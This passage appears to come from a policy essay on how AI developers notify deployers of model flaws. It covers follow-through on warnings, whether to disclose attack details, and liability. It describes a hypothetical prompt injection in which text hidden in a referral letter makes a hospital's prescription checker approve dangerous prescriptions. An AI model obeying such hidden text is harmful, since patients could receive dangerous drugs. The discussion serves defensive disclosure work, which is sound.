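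Acting on a warning is harder for deployers than for a website owner, who can delete a leaked file in a minute. A hospital may need a safety review to change models, and a pharmacist who checks prescriptions as a precaution has to keep doing it for weeks. Research on drug warnings suggests that such precautions fade. Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of the FDA's drug warnings in 2012. They found that advice to monitor patients more closely generally led doctors to prescribe the drug less, but increased monitoring only modestly and for a short time. Warnings about one group of patients also often changed the treatment of others. Each update should therefore repeat any precaution that still applies and say which patients don't need it.

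A developer can see when a customer stops sending requests to the faulty version, much as the researchers rescanned servers every day. But it can't see whether a pharmacist is checking the answers, so it has to ask the customer.

### Details that could help an attacker

The prompt that makes a model misbehave is as useful to an attacker as it is to a deployer testing its own product. Suppose a certain sentence, hidden in a referral letter, makes a hospital's AI prescription checker approve anything. If the developer puts that sentence in its notice, every hospital can test its checker within minutes, but anyone else who gets the email could use the sentence to get a dangerous prescription approved.

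Researchers searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit the Heartbleed flaw before it became public. The first attempt came less than 22 hours afterwards. By the end of the month they had counted 5,948 attempts on three networks, but about two-thirds of these came from two free services that used the same method as attackers to let people test whether a server was vulnerable.

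The usual compromise is to describe the symptoms and the remedy but not the method of attack. The hospital would learn that text hidden in a referral letter can make the tool approve a dangerous prescription, and that it should stop the tool reading letters until Friday. Without the method, the hospital can't tell whether its own tool is vulnerable, so it has to take the precaution either way, and it may have to restrict a whole task when only one file format is dangerous. It also has to trust the developer that the danger is real. An attacker who reads even this short description would know where to start looking.

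Developers can give the full method to vetted recipients, such as large software suppliers with their own security teams, who can test their products and tell their customers the results. Smaller deployers have to rely on the broader precaution in the meantime. Email adds to the risk of a leak. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that nearly every email campaign they reviewed had trouble with inaccurate addresses, which sent information to the wrong people. To protect the details, some researchers instead sent a brief message with a personal link to them, but Li and colleagues found that most people never open the link. A developer can therefore put the precaution in the email and only the method behind the link.

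For a hosted model, the developer can often run the test itself. It can search its records for requests that contain the hidden sentence and tell each customer how many it found, without revealing what it searched for. It could also offer a page where a customer enters its own access key and the developer runs the attack against a copy of that customer's set-up. Maass and colleagues gave website owners a similar page, which could scan only the owner's site, and 116 of the 1,055 recipients used it to confirm that their repair had worked. But under some customers' contracts the developer keeps no prompts, so it would have nothing to search. Neither service would help a hospital that runs open weights on its own computers.

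Once attackers have the method, the developer should publish enough for deployers to test their products, unless the method could cause far greater harm elsewhere. For example, a prompt that gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret even if a few people have it, because a hospital using the model can block such requests without seeing the prompt.

### Does a notice admit liability?

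A developer's lawyers may fear, with some reason, that an injured patient's family will produce the notice in court. In American courts, a claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but courts have disagreed about whether it also excludes recall letters. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, lists recalls among the circumstances courts consider when deciding whether a product was defective.

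Saying nothing is also risky, because in many American states a seller that learns of a serious danger after the sale can be liable for failing to warn customers it could have identified and reached. A developer with a list of accounts would struggle to argue that it couldn't reach its customers, but courts haven't settled whether a hosted model counts as a product, so the rule may not apply. False reassurance, which was part of the complaint against Blackbaud, can be worse than either warning customers or saying nothing.

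Careful wording reduces the legal risk without making the notice less useful. The developer can include facts such as "Version 4.2 doubled the dose in 41 of 200 tests", which a claimant's lawyers would probably find in its files anyway. It can leave out opinions about fault, such as "We should have tested this before release", because they don't help a pharmacist who is using the model. The developer can explain the cause in the final report, when it is more likely to be right.

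The developer can also state in the notice that it is not an admission of fault. US regulations protect medical device makers in a similar way, since reporting an incident to the FDA is not necessarily an admission that the device caused it. A law on AI notices could go further and bar claimants from using the notice to prove fault, while still letting them use the test records behind it.

Deployers also worry about liability, because a hospital that carries on as before after a warning will find it hard to defend itself if a patient is hurt. A developer can therefore pass the risk to the hospital by announcing that the model "may be unreliable in medical settings" and that customers should "exercise appropriate caution", even though this doesn't tell the hospital which prescriptions to check. A regulator could discourage such notices by refusing to count one as sent until it names the affected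 versions and at least one precaution that the recipient can take.
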